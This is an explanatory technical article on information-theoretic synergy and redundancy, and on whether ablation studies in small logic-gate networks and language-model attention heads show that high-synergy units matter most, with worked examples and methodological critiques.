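# Do high-synergy units matter most for neural network performance? The ablation evidence

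## Background: synergy, redundancy and knocking out units

In information theory, synergy is information about a target that is available only from several sources together. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* with two letters. One contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, so a reader with only one letter learns nothing about the message. If both letters contained the plain message, the information would be redundant, because either letter would be enough.

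Artificial neural networks also hold information in this joint form, and a few researchers have tested how much their performance depends on it. They score each unit of a trained network by its synergy with other units, disable the units from highest score to lowest, and measure how fast performance falls. They then repeat the process in another order for comparison. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, did this with small networks that had learned simple logical functions. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, did it with language models. Both groups found that disabling the high-synergy units first did more damage.

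Such a result directly supports the modest claim that the synergy score identifies units the network cannot easily do without, but it leaves open whether those units matter *because of* their synergy. High-synergy units might also be more active than the rest, carry more information of every kind, or sit at a depth where any damage severely harms performance. The score would then identify important units even if synergy contributed nothing to their importance.

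A unit can be a neuron, an attention head or an expert. A neuron is the smallest. It multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to give one number. Neurons that work side by side form a layer, whose outputs feed the next layer. Most language models are transformers, whose layers also contain attention heads. For each word or word fragment in a text, a head computes which earlier fragments are relevant and copies information from them to the current position. An expert is a bigger block, one of many parallel sub-networks in a layer. A routing component selects only a few experts to process each fragment. Proca and colleagues scored neurons. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues scored attention heads in most of their models and experts in one.

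### Mutual information

All of these scores rest on mutual information, and that in turn rests on entropy, the measure of how uncertain a variable is. For a variable $Y$ with outcomes $y$, the entropy is

$$H(Y) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(y)}$$

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit; a variable with four equally likely outcomes has 2. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$:

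$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

where $H(Y|X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known.

*Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014) gives an example with three visual neurons and four equally likely images. Each neuron fires for two of the four images, so its response cuts the possibilities from four to two. This reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, which means each neuron provides 1 bit about the image. These amounts sum to 3 bits, but the three neurons together cannot provide more than the initial 2 bits of uncertainty. The sum is too high because two of the neurons respond identically and so provide the same 1 bit.

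Mutual information alone cannot separate redundancy from synergy. It measures the total information that each neuron or group of neurons carries, but not how a group's total divides among its members.

### Dividing the information from two sources

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition (PID). With two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$, PID divides the information about the target into redundant information $R$, which each source provides separately, unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$, which only one source provides, and synergy $S$, which the sources provide only together. Human eyesight has all three. Each eye sees a strip at the edge of the visual field that the other misses (unique), both see much the same colours (redundant), and depth perception needs both eyes at once (synergistic).

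Three equations tie these parts to quantities that can in principle be computed from data:

$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1$$

$$I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual information. The right-hand sides contain four unknowns, and three equations cannot fix four unknowns. Subtracting the first two equations from the third shows what they do fix:

$$S - R = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y)$$

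Shannon's information theory gives synergy minus redundancy, but not either amount separately. If the difference is zero, a pair of units could have no synergy and no redundancy, or large and equal amounts of both.

Someone has to supply a fourth equation, and the usual way is to define redundancy. The minimum mutual information (MMI) rule sets it equal to the smaller of the two single-source amounts:

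$$R = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}$$

The rest follows. The weaker source has no unique information, since everything it provides counts as redundant. The stronger source's unique information is the difference between the two amounts. What remains of the total is synergy:

$$S = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - \max\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}$$

In words, synergy under this rule is what the weaker source adds for someone who already knows the stronger one.

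For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair bits, and let the target be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Knowing either bit alone leaves the target equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each source alone provides 0 bits. Both together determine the target and provide 1 bit. The rule therefore gives redundancy $R = \min(0,0) = 0$ bits and synergy $S = 1 - 0 = 1$ bit.

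Now let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two copies of one fair bit, with that same bit as the target. Each source alone provides 1 bit of information about the target, and both together also provide 1 bit, because the second copy adds nothing, so $R = \min(1,1) = 1$ and $S = 1 - 1 = 0$.

### How much depends on the choice of rule

Wibral and colleagues treat clear-cut answers like those two as a minimal requirement for any measure, but Liardi and colleagues describe a recently proposed measure that finds unique information even in two identical sources. The choice of measure matters in less obvious cases too. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 measures and no consensus, partly because several properties that people want from a redundancy measure contradict one another.

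The best-known disagreement between measures concerns two independent fair bits whose target is the pair of them, so that it has four equally likely values. Intuitively, each source provides its own bit and nothing overlaps. The MMI rule compares only the amounts of information the sources provide. Both provide 1 bit, so it gives 1 bit of redundancy, and because the total is 2 bits, it must also give 1 bit of synergy (a calculation made for this reference). Other measures give two bits of unique information and no synergy. One of them, which Wibral and colleagues describe, starts from the idea that if a source has unique information, its owner should be able to design a bet that someone with only the other source will lose on average. The owner of either bit can do that here.

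This matters for the network studies because their targets also have several parts. Proca and colleagues took the whole next layer as the target, while Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the joint future of two units. The strongest argument for the MMI rule is a proof by Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, that a broad class of measures reduces to it when the target is a single variable and all the variables are jointly Gaussian (the many-variable version of the bell curve). Outside those conditions, as in these studies, the rule is a convenient convention. Riedl and Rosas (2026), who favour using PID on AI systems, say in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the rule may not suit more general settings, though it still gives an upper bound on redundancy.

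Because the equations fix $S - R$, a rule that makes redundancy as large as possible also makes synergy as large as possible, so an MMI synergy value is best read as an upper bound too. Proca and colleagues repeated their analysis with Williams and Beer's original redundancy measure and got consistent results. This is only limited reassurance, because the original measure also gives one bit of redundancy for the two independent bits.

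Adding two sources together can also produce high synergy, without the intricate combination seen in the exclusive-or. Barrett's Gaussian examples include two uncorrelated sources that each correlate equally with the target, as happens when the target is their sum plus noise. With both correlations at 0.5, Barrett's formulas give 0.21 bits from each source alone and 0.50 bits from both, which makes 0.29 bits of synergy under the MMI rule (again calculated for this reference).

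### From brain scans to ablation

Interest in synergistic units came from brain imaging. *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) used scans of 100 people at rest to estimate synergy and redundancy between every pair of 232 brain regions, then ranked each region by how synergistic and how redundant its interactions were. Redundancy dominated in the primary sensory and motor areas, while synergy was relatively more prominent in association cortex, which combines input from several senses and takes part in memory, social thinking and cognitive control. The human brain also relied more on synergy than the brains of other primates did.

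Proca and colleagues cite this line of work as their motivation, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied its ranking method to language models. Luppi, Mediano and Rosas co-wrote all three studies, so the studies are not independent.

A map of this kind is correlational. It shows where synergy is high while a system runs, but not whether the system would run worse without that synergy. For example, a neuron in an artificial network could have an output that matches the correct answer every time, but connections to the next layer that all have a weight of zero. It would carry a full bit of information about the answer but contribute nothing to the network's output. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues make the same distinction about their own work, calling their first results "purely observational" before they turn to interventions.

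Ablation, also called lesioning or knocking out, means disabling a unit in a trained network, for instance by setting its output to zero, and testing the network again without retraining it. If accuracy drops, the intact network depended on that unit. Neuroscientists have long learned from damaged brains in this way, but researchers can restore an artificial network after each lesion, so they can test every unit in turn, or thousands of combinations.

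Plausible scores have failed this test before. In image-recognition networks, a popular measure of a neuron was its class selectivity, which compares its average activity $\mu_{max}$ for the kind of image that excites it most with its average activity $\mu_{-max}$ for all other kinds:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

A neuron that fires only for cats has a selectivity of 1. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared neurons' selectivity with the damage from ablating them and found that highly selective neurons were no more important than neurons with no clear preference. The results were similar when mutual information replaced selectivity. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review that discusses the finding, raises the question "If selectivity is not predictive of unit importance,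 what is?" Synergy is one candidate. Another, proposed in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), is how far a neuron's incoming weights move during training from their random starting distribution, which did correlate with the loss of accuracy.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reported that selectivity was a reasonably good predictor of a unit's importance after all, if importance was measured by accuracy on particular image classes rather than overall accuracy. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), experiments that removed many neurons in sequence, unlike those that removed them one at a time, also suggested that selectivity was beneficial. Redundancy may explain the conflict, because when two neurons carry the same information, performance drops only if both are removed. A unit's apparent importance therefore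 depends on which other units are missing and on whether the experimenter measures class accuracy or overall accuracy.

All ablation procedures also share a limit. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that ablation disables a neuron in a network that was trained with that neuron present. The damage shows what the trained network relies on, but a network trained without that neuron, or discouraged during training from developing the property in question, might have learned another way to do the task. Even a clean ablation result for synergy would therefore leave open whether a network needs to develop synergy to perform well.

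## How a unit is given a synergy score

Proca et al. and Urbina-Rodriguez et al. both record activity in a trained network as it runs, compute the synergy of every pair of units, and use the results to rank the units. They differ in what they record, which target they choose, and how they turn the pair scores into a ranking. These choices determine what kind of unit ranks highest.

### Neurons in small networks

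Proca and colleagues ran their lesion experiments on networks with two inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and an output. Each network had learned a logic gate, either COPY, which always outputs its first input, or exclusive-or. After training, the researchers froze the weights, ran the networks on test inputs and recorded each neuron's activation, which in these networks is never negative.

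Mutual information depends on probabilities, which are hard to estimate for continuous values because an exact value such as 1.37 may never recur. The researchers therefore sorted each activation into one of three bins between 0 and 5, the range where most activations fell. They used the frequency of each combination of bins as its probability. They used only three bins so that each combination would have enough samples.

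Next they computed the synergy of every pair of neurons in a layer under the MMI rule, with the two neurons as the sources and the state of the whole next layer as the target. In a layer of ten neurons, there are 45 pairs and each neuron belongs to nine of them. A neuron's synergy score is the average synergy of its nine pairs. The lesion order ranks neurons only against others in the same layer.

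To illustrate one of those pairwise values, suppose a network has learned exclusive-or and its four possible inputs are equally likely. One neuron is active only for the input (1,0) and another only for (0,1). The next layer has two states, one for when the two input values differ and one for when they match. If the first neuron is active, the values must differ. If it is silent, three inputs remain possible, and the values differ in one of them. Either neuron alone therefore provides 0.31 bits of information about the next layer, while both together determine its state and provide 1 bit. The pair has 0.31 bits of redundancy, and the remaining 0.69 bits are synergy.

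The binning can hide variation in a neuron's activity. If the three bins are equally wide, the first runs from 0 to about 1.67, so a neuron that varies between 0 and 1.5 looks constant and gets a score of zero. The next layer could still depend on that variation, because a large weight can amplify a small difference.

Proca and colleagues ran two checks on these choices. The first was the repeat with Williams and Beer's original measure, $I_{\min}$, which compares the sources separately for each outcome $y$ of the target and then averages:

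$$R_{\min} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min_i I(X_i;Y=y)$$

Here $I(X_i;Y=y)$ is the information that source $i$ provides about the particular outcome $y$. The MMI rule and $I_{\min}$ give different results when, for example, there are three equally likely outcomes, one neuron is active only for the first and another is active only for the third. Each neuron provides 0.92 bits overall, so the MMI rule counts all 0.92 as redundant and leaves 0.67 bits of synergy. $I_{\min}$ accounts for the neurons being informative about different outcomes, and gives 0.58 bits of redundancy, 0.33 bits of unique information for each neuron and 0.33 bits of synergy (all calculated for this reference).

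The researchers likewise found slightly higher synergy under the MMI rule. They got consistent results with $I_{\min}$, including in the lesion experiments on networks with ten and twenty neurons per layer. They concede that neither measure has a meaningful operational interpretation, such as one based on winning a bet. They chose the two because earlier work had applied them to neural data and both require little computation for many sources.

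In the second check, the researchers changed the bins. Instead of using fixed limits, they set each layer's range from the spread of its activations and placed the boundaries so that each bin held the same number of samples. With 3, 4, 5 and 10 such bins, the summary statistics for whole networks were qualitatively similar to the original ones. They do not report repeating the lesion experiments with these bins, so it is unclear whether individual neurons would keep their ranks.

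It is also unclear whether Proca and colleagues ordered the lesions by the amount of synergy or by its share of the total information. In the results they display, they divide synergy by mutual information, which turns an amount in bits into a share. For the lesion experiments, they mention only the average pairwise synergy and don't specify whether they divided it first. The choice can change the ranking. A pair with 0.1 bits of information, all of it synergistic, has a higher share than a pair with 1 bit, half of it synergistic (100% against 50%), but fewer bits of synergy (0.1 against 0.5). If the order is based on bits, neurons that carry a lot of information are more likely to score high.

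### Reducing an attention head to one number per token

To get recordings from models that produce text, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: grammar correction, parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, creative thinking, and emotional and social understanding. The easiest prompts call for correcting a sentence like "He go to school every day", and others call for a poem or a dialogue. The models generated 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) in response to each prompt.

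At every token, an attention head outputs a vector, which is a list of numbers. The researchers reduced this vector $v$ to its length, also called the L2 norm:

$$a = \sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_d^2}$$

Each head thus yields a series of 100 lengths per prompt. For the one model whose units are experts rather than heads, the series consists of the lengths of the expert's output vector. The paper does not specify what value an expert gets at tokens where the model does not use it.

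Using only the vector's length discards its direction. The vectors (3,4), (4,3) and (−5,0) all have length 5, yet they would affect later layers differently. A head that passes on new information at every token, but always at the same strength, would appear to do nothing. The researchers acknowledge that the length is a simplification and suggest that future work should use the geometry of the vectors. Their formula also measures the vector before the head's output weights transform it, so a long vector may not contribute much to the rest of the model.

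### Synergy over time

These recordings have no obvious target. A head has no single "next layer" in the way a neuron in a small feedforward network does, because what it writes remains available to all later layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore followed the brain research and used the pair's own future. For heads $A$ and $B$, the quantity to divide is how much their lengths at token $t$ reveal about their lengths at token $t+1$, known as the time-delayed mutual information:

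$$I(A_t,B_t;\,A_{t+1},B_{t+1})$$

Ordinary PID could treat the joint future as one target, but it would then describe only how the two heads hold the information at token $t$, not how they hold it at token $t+1$. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) extends PID to cover both tokens. At each token, information can be redundant, unique to $A$, unique to $B$, or synergistic. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) pairs each option at $t$ with each option at $t+1$, which gives $4 \times 4 = 16$ terms, each written with an arrow. For example, information that is unique to $A$ and then unique to $B$ has moved from one head to the other, while information that is unique to $A$ and then redundant has been copied.

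The synergy score uses the term Syn→Syn, which measures information that only the pair holds, both at token $t$ and at token $t+1$. Mediano and colleagues give an example with two bits that take new random values at each step, except that whether they match stays the same. Neither bit predicts anything by itself, and no single future bit is predictable. Only whether the bits match carries over, and this 1 bit of information belongs entirely to Syn→Syn.

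In another of their examples, the first bit becomes the exclusive-or of the two old bits, and the second becomes random. The past is synergistic here too, because predicting the new first bit takes both old ones. But the information ends up in a single bit, so it counts toward the synergistic-to-unique term, and Syn→Syn is zero. If two attention heads combined their information and the result ended up in only one of them, it would add nothing to the pair's language-model score.

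For redundancy, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the corresponding term, Red→Red. Following Luppi and colleagues, they chose these two terms because both capture interactions that persist over time. This is a reasonable way to describe a brain at rest but a less natural way to describe a transformer, where much of the computation takes place within a single token as early layers feed later ones. Comparing one token with the next does not measure this flow directly. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues note that a transformer allows several definitions of time.

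### Which redundancy rule the language-model study used

ΦID has the same gap as PID, with one equation too few. Mediano and colleagues show that ordinary mutual information and a PID redundancy measure together give 15 equations for the 16 terms. The missing one has to define redundancy at both ends at once. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, who scored attention heads in nearly the same way, write out the MMI version. For Red→Red it is the smallest of four amounts:

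$$\min\{I(A_t;A_{t+1}),\; I(A_t;B_{t+1}),\; I(B_t;A_{t+1}),\; I(B_t;B_{t+1})\}$$

Red→Red is therefore high only if each head predicts both its own next length and the other's. The remaining terms are calculated by subtraction, ending with Syn→Syn, which is what is left after subtracting the other 15 terms.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues probably used MMI with a Gaussian estimator. Their methods section gives the formula for $I_{\min}$, but probably only to explain PID in general. Riedl and Rosas describe the same study as using MMI, and Rosas co-wrote both papers. The study computed its values with a code library from the Imperial MIND Lab. The lab's *Welcome to phyid’s documentation!* says the library handles both continuous and discrete data, so the choice of library alone doesn't settle the question. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information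 Decomposition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2024), a brain-imaging paper from the same circle of researchers, describes the code as having a "Gaussian MMI solver". The lengths are also continuous numbers, which would normally need binning for $I_{\min}$, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues mention no binning.

If so, the estimator limits the kind of synergy the study could find. A Gaussian estimator calculates information from correlations alone. For two variables with correlation $\rho$, the formula is

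$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

In the example where only whether two bits match carries over from past to future, every correlation between past and future is zero, so a Gaussian estimator would find no information and no synergy. The same is true of exclusive-or. The estimator can detect the additive kind of synergy in Barrett's Gaussian example.

Another weakness of the MMI version is that it can give unrelated heads a high Syn→Syn value. Liardi and colleagues discuss two time series that are each predictable from their own past but barely related. One would expect the information in such a pair to be mostly unique. An extreme case is two independent fair bits that both keep their value from one step to the next. Each predicts its own future, for a total of 2 bits. Under the formula that Zhang and colleagues write out, Red→Red is correctly zero, but Syn→Syn is 2 bits, and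 several other terms become negative to keep the total correct. For any two unrelated heads, Syn→Syn equals twice the self-predictability of the less predictable one. Both results were calculated for this reference.

A head can therefore get a high synergy score just because its output length changes slowly and predictably. How much this inflates the published scores depends on how steady the lengths are from token to token, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not report.

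### From pairs to ranks

The next step resembles the one in the small networks. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged each pair's synergy and redundancy over all tokens and prompts, then averaged each head's values over all the pairs it belongs to. A model with 300 heads has 44,850 pairs, and each head belongs to 299 of them.

To order the heads, the researchers ranked all the heads in the model by synergy and again by redundancy, then subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. The result is the synergy–redundancy rank. The table shows the calculation for four heads with invented values, where 4 is the highest rank.

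| Head | Synergy (bits) | Redundancy (bits) | Synergy rank | Redundancy rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.60 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Head B ranks first because it has the lowest redundancy of the four, although head A has two and a half times as much synergy. In absolute terms, B is still more redundant than synergistic. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* similarly warns that a positive difference for a brain region means only that its balance leans towards synergy compared with the rest of the brain.

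Ranks make it possible to compare two quantities that may differ greatly in size, but they don't show how large the gaps between values are. B's synergy exceeds C's by 0.01 bits and A's exceeds B's by 0.30 bits, yet each gap counts as one place. Zhang and colleagues instead subtract the values themselves and order the heads by the difference. With the invented numbers, B still comes first, but D moves ahead of A.

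The subtraction makes it harder to show that synergy makes a head important. Researchers who remove the heads with the highest synergy–redundancy rank are removing heads with little redundancy as well as heads with a lot of synergy, so either property could explain the damage. For example, unrelated but steady heads would rank near the top because the MMI formula gives them high Syn→Syn and zero Red→Red, even though what they carry is best described as unique information. Removing heads in order of synergy alone, and separately in order of low redundancy alone, would help show which property matters.

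### What pairs leave out

Both scoring methods consider two units at a time because the number of terms in a full decomposition grows very quickly with the number of sources. Riedl and Rosas note that the decomposition becomes intractable for six or more sources, and that the language-model results therefore concern only synergy between pairs.

A score based on pairs of units can miss synergy among three. Suppose three neurons each carry an independent fair bit, and the next layer computes whether the number of 1s is odd. Any two of the neurons provide no information about the result, because the third is equally likely to make the count odd or even. All three together provide 1 bit. Every pair has zero synergy, so each neuron scores zero, even though the result depends on all three.

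Proca and colleagues compared their pairwise values with a version that treats the whole layer as one set of sources and defines synergy as the information lost by removing the single neuron whose removal does the least damage. Both versions changed similarly with the choice of task and with dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off. However, the comparison used averages over whole networks, and the whole-layer version does not score neurons individually, so the comparison cannot show whether the lesion order missed neurons whose synergy involves larger groups.

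Averaging over pairs also favours units with many weak partners over units with one strong partner. In a layer of ten neurons, a neuron with 0.9 bits of synergy with one neighbour and none with the other eight scores 0.1, while a neuron with 0.2 bits in every pair scores 0.2. In a model with 300 heads, a single strong partnership would barely raise a head's average over 299 pairs, although such partnerships would be expected if one head supplies an input that another depends on.

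### One name, two measurements

By this point, the two scores have little in common besides the word "synergy" and the use of pairs.

| | Small logic-gate networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Attention head or expert |
| Recorded value | Activation, sorted into three bins | Length of the output vector at each token |
| Target for a pair | State of the whole next layer | The same pair's lengths at the next token |
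| Synergy that counts | All synergy about the target | Only synergy that is still synergy one token later |
| Role of redundancy | Not subtracted | Subtracted as a rank |
| Units ranked against | Others in the same layer | All others in the model |

The targets matter most for the question of performance. In the small networks, the target is the part of the network that receives the neurons' signals. For neurons in the second hidden layer, this is the output layer, so their score directly concerns the network's answer, though not whether that answer is right. In the language models, the score calculation includes neither the predicted token nor the correctness of the answer.

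If a third unit in the next layer computes the exclusive-or of two units, and neither provides any information about it alone, the method of Proca and colleagues gives the pair a full bit of synergy. The target in the language-model score excludes the third unit, so the same interaction adds nothing to that score unless it also affects the pair's own future. Even then, a Gaussian estimator would not detect it.

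So although both studies find that high-scoring units matter more than others, the second does not replicate the first. An alternative explanation for one result won't necessarily explain the other.

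## What removing a unit does to each kind of information

Both research teams explain their ablation results by saying that synergy is fragile. Proca and colleagues argue that removing one synergistic neuron can change the information that all its partners carry, and that this does not happen with redundant or unique information. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say their results agree with theoretical predictions about fragility. Riedl and Rosas also write that the failure of a single element can disrupt synergy.

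In the two-letter example from the start of the background section, if someone burns either the encrypted message or the instructions for decrypting it, the reader learns nothing. If both letters contain the plain message, burning one does no harm. If each letter contains a different half of the plain message, burning one destroys that half, even though neither half was synergistic.

### The information lost with one unit

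Suppose two units, $X_1$ and $X_2$, carry information about a target $Y$. Together they provide $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$. Once $X_1$ is gone, only $I(X_2;Y)$ remains. The loss is the difference:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_2;Y) = (R+U_1+U_2+S) - (R+U_2) = U_1 + S$$

Removing $X_1$ reduces the information the pair provides about $Y$ by the conditional mutual information $I(X_1;Y|X_2)$, which is what $X_1$ adds once $X_2$ is known. This loss includes both the synergy and the information unique to $X_1$. The pair keeps its redundant information because $X_2$ still provides it.

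The sum $U_1+S$ is also the same under every redundancy rule. The choice of rule only affects how much of the sum counts as unique and how much as synergistic. The loss from removing one unit therefore cannot show which of the two the unit was carrying.

Proca and colleagues similarly write that dropout disrupts both synergistic and unique information during training, because both rely on individual neurons. This claim is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the lesion results, which singles out synergy.

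A narrower version of the fragility argument does hold. Removing $X_1$ costs $U_1+S$ and removing $X_2$ costs $U_2+S$, so the average cost is

$$S + \tfrac{1}{2}(U_1+U_2)$$

Removing either unit from a pair destroys the pair's synergistic information, but it destroys unique information only if that unit held it. For the same total information, a more synergistic pair therefore loses more on average when one unit is removed. The gap grows with group size. If ten units provide 1 bit only when all ten are present, removing any one destroys the whole bit, whereas if each provides its own tenth of a bit, removing one destroys only that tenth.

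However, this compares groups that carry equal amounts of information, while the ablation studies compare units within one network, and those units can carry very different amounts. Removing a unit with 1 bit of unique information and no synergy removes more information than removing a unit with half a bit of synergy and no unique information.

Under the MMI rule, score and loss are even more closely linked. The less informative unit in a pair has no unique information, so removing it loses exactly $S$. Removing the other unit loses at least that much. A pair's MMI synergy is therefore the smaller of the two possible losses, calculated before either unit is removed. By definition, then, removing high-synergy units destroys a lot of information about the target, and an experiment that found only this would tell us nothing new.

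### Why performance still has to be measured

The experiments measure performance, which the information-loss formula does not determine. One reason is that mutual information describes what an ideal decoder could extract by adapting to each removal, whereas the later layers of a lesioned network keep their original weights. Those layers may be unable to use the information that remains, and they may never have used the information that was lost.

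The formula also applies only to the target that the score uses, and neither study uses the correct answer as its target. In the small networks, the target is the next layer, parts of which may have no effect on the answer. In the language models, the target is the pair's own future, so removing a head also removes part of the target.

The formula for a pair is exact only if no other unit carries the same information. Suppose two units in a layer hold independent fair bits, a third holds their exclusive-or, and the next layer takes input only from the third. The first two units have 1 bit of synergy as a pair, so each scores 0.5 when averaged over its two pairs. The third scores 0 because it determines the state of the next layer by itself. Removing the first two units does no damage, while removing the third reduces the network to guessing (calculated for this reference), so the synergy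 score ranks the units in the reverse order of their importance.

A link between synergy scores and performance is an empirical finding, whereas a link between synergy and information loss follows from the definition of synergy. Because the definition does not imply the link with performance, it cannot explain it.

### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

Two small networks built by hand for this reference show how poorly synergy can predict the damage from removing a unit. Both compute the exclusive-or of two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, using two hidden units. Each hidden unit applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. An output above 0.5 counts as 1.

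Network A counts the inputs that are on and corrects for the case where both are:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1), \quad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

Network B has one unit for each of the two inputs that should give 1:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1), \quad y = h_1 + h_2$$

| Input | A: $h_1$ | A: $h_2$ | A: output | B: $h_1$ | B: $h_2$ | B: output |
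|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The target is the output, and the four inputs are equally likely. In network A, $h_1$ alone determines the output, which is 1 when $h_1$ is 1 and 0 when $h_1$ is 0 or 2. So $h_1$ provides the full 1 bit and $h_2$ adds nothing. The synergy is 0 under the MMI rule, and any rule without negative terms gives the same answer.

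The hidden units of network B are the two neurons from the worked example in the previous section, so they have 0.69 bits of synergy under the MMI rule.

Now remove one unit by setting it to zero:

| Removed unit | Unique information | Synergy | Information lost | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $h_1$ | 0.69 bits | 0 bits | 0.69 bits | 50% |
| A: $h_2$ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 75% |
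| B: $h_1$ or $h_2$ | 0 bits | 0.69 bits | 0.69 bits | 75% |

Removing $h_1$ from network A destroys the same amount of information as removing either unit from network B. The lost information is all unique in A and all synergistic in B, but the loss does twice as much damage in A (50 percentage points) as in B (25).

Removing $h_2$ from network A destroys no information about the answer, yet accuracy falls by 25 points. The output becomes $h_1$, which is 2 when both inputs are on, and the threshold of 0.5 turns that into a wrong 1. A new readout that treated 2 as 0 would restore perfect accuracy, but ablation experiments keep the original readout.

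A unit can therefore matter without being highly synergistic, even in a task that depends entirely on combining two inputs. The exclusive-or of the inputs is purely synergistic in both networks, but whether the hidden units are synergistic depends on how the network solves the task. Hand-built networks cannot show which solution training favours, so the lesion experiments on trained networks are needed to answer that.

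### Synergy in behaviour and in mechanism

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022) distinguish mechanisms from behaviours in *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*. A mechanism is the rule by which a system works, and it is high-order if it involves three or more elements in a way that does not break down into pairs. A behaviour is a statistical pattern in what the system does. Synergy is a high-order behaviour, but it can arise without a high-order mechanism.

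Their example has three magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, in which every pair tends to point in opposite directions. At most two of the three pairs can do so at once. The rule involves only pairs, yet the whole system has much more statistical dependence than the three pairs added together. If the six arrangements in which the spins are not all the same are equally likely, the whole system has 0.42 bits of dependence and the pairs add up to 0.25 bits (calculated for this reference).

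Network B is similar. Its output is the plain sum of two units, so neither unit changes how the other affects the output. The synergy comes from how the two units' activity is distributed. They are never on together, and each responds to a case that the other misses.

Pérez-Reche (2026) reviews such cases in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* and concludes that observational data alone cannot uniquely establish a mechanism. Establishing one requires additional assumptions about the system's structure, sufficiently detailed data on how it changes over time, or interventions. A group mechanism can leave a synergistic trace, but *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) reports that the strength of this trace depends in a complex, non-linear way on the balance between group and lower-order mechanisms, so more synergy does not necessarily mean a stronger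 group mechanism.

Ablation is an intervention, so it can provide evidence about how a network works. But removing one unit at a time shows only how much the network relies on that unit. To test whether two units work jointly, an experimenter has to compare the effects of removing each one alone with the effect of removing both.

### Removing two units together

Many ablation studies make this comparison by testing whether the joint damage is larger than the sum of the separate damages. When it is, researchers often call the units synergistic. Information theory defines synergy differently, and the two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same units.

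Suppose a readout takes the exclusive-or of two units that carry independent fair bits. Removing either unit lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, which is chance, so removing both lowers it no further. The separate losses add up to 100 points, but the joint loss is only 50. Now suppose the two units are copies of one bit and the readout needs only one of them. Removing one does nothing, but removing both lowers accuracy by 50 points, so the joint loss for this purely redundant pair exceeds the sum of the separate losses.

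The table adds two intermediate cases, in which the readout computes AND (1 only if both bits are 1) or OR (1 if at least one bit is 1). Removing a unit again means setting it to zero. All values were calculated for this reference.

| Readout | Synergy under MMI | Loss from removing one unit | Loss from removing both | Joint loss divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of independent bits | 1 bit | 50 points | 50 points | 0.5 |
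| AND of independent bits | 0.5 bits | 25 points | 25 points | 0.5 |
| OR of independent bits | 0.5 bits | 25 points | 75 points | 1.5 |
| Either of two copies | 0 bits | 0 points | 50 points | No finite value |

AND and OR are mirror images, and their units have the same amounts of redundancy and synergy. Their ratios differ only because removal sets the units to 0. If it set them to 1 instead, AND's ratio would be 1.5 and OR's would be 0.5. So the ratio depends on both the replacement value the experimenter chooses and how the units share information.

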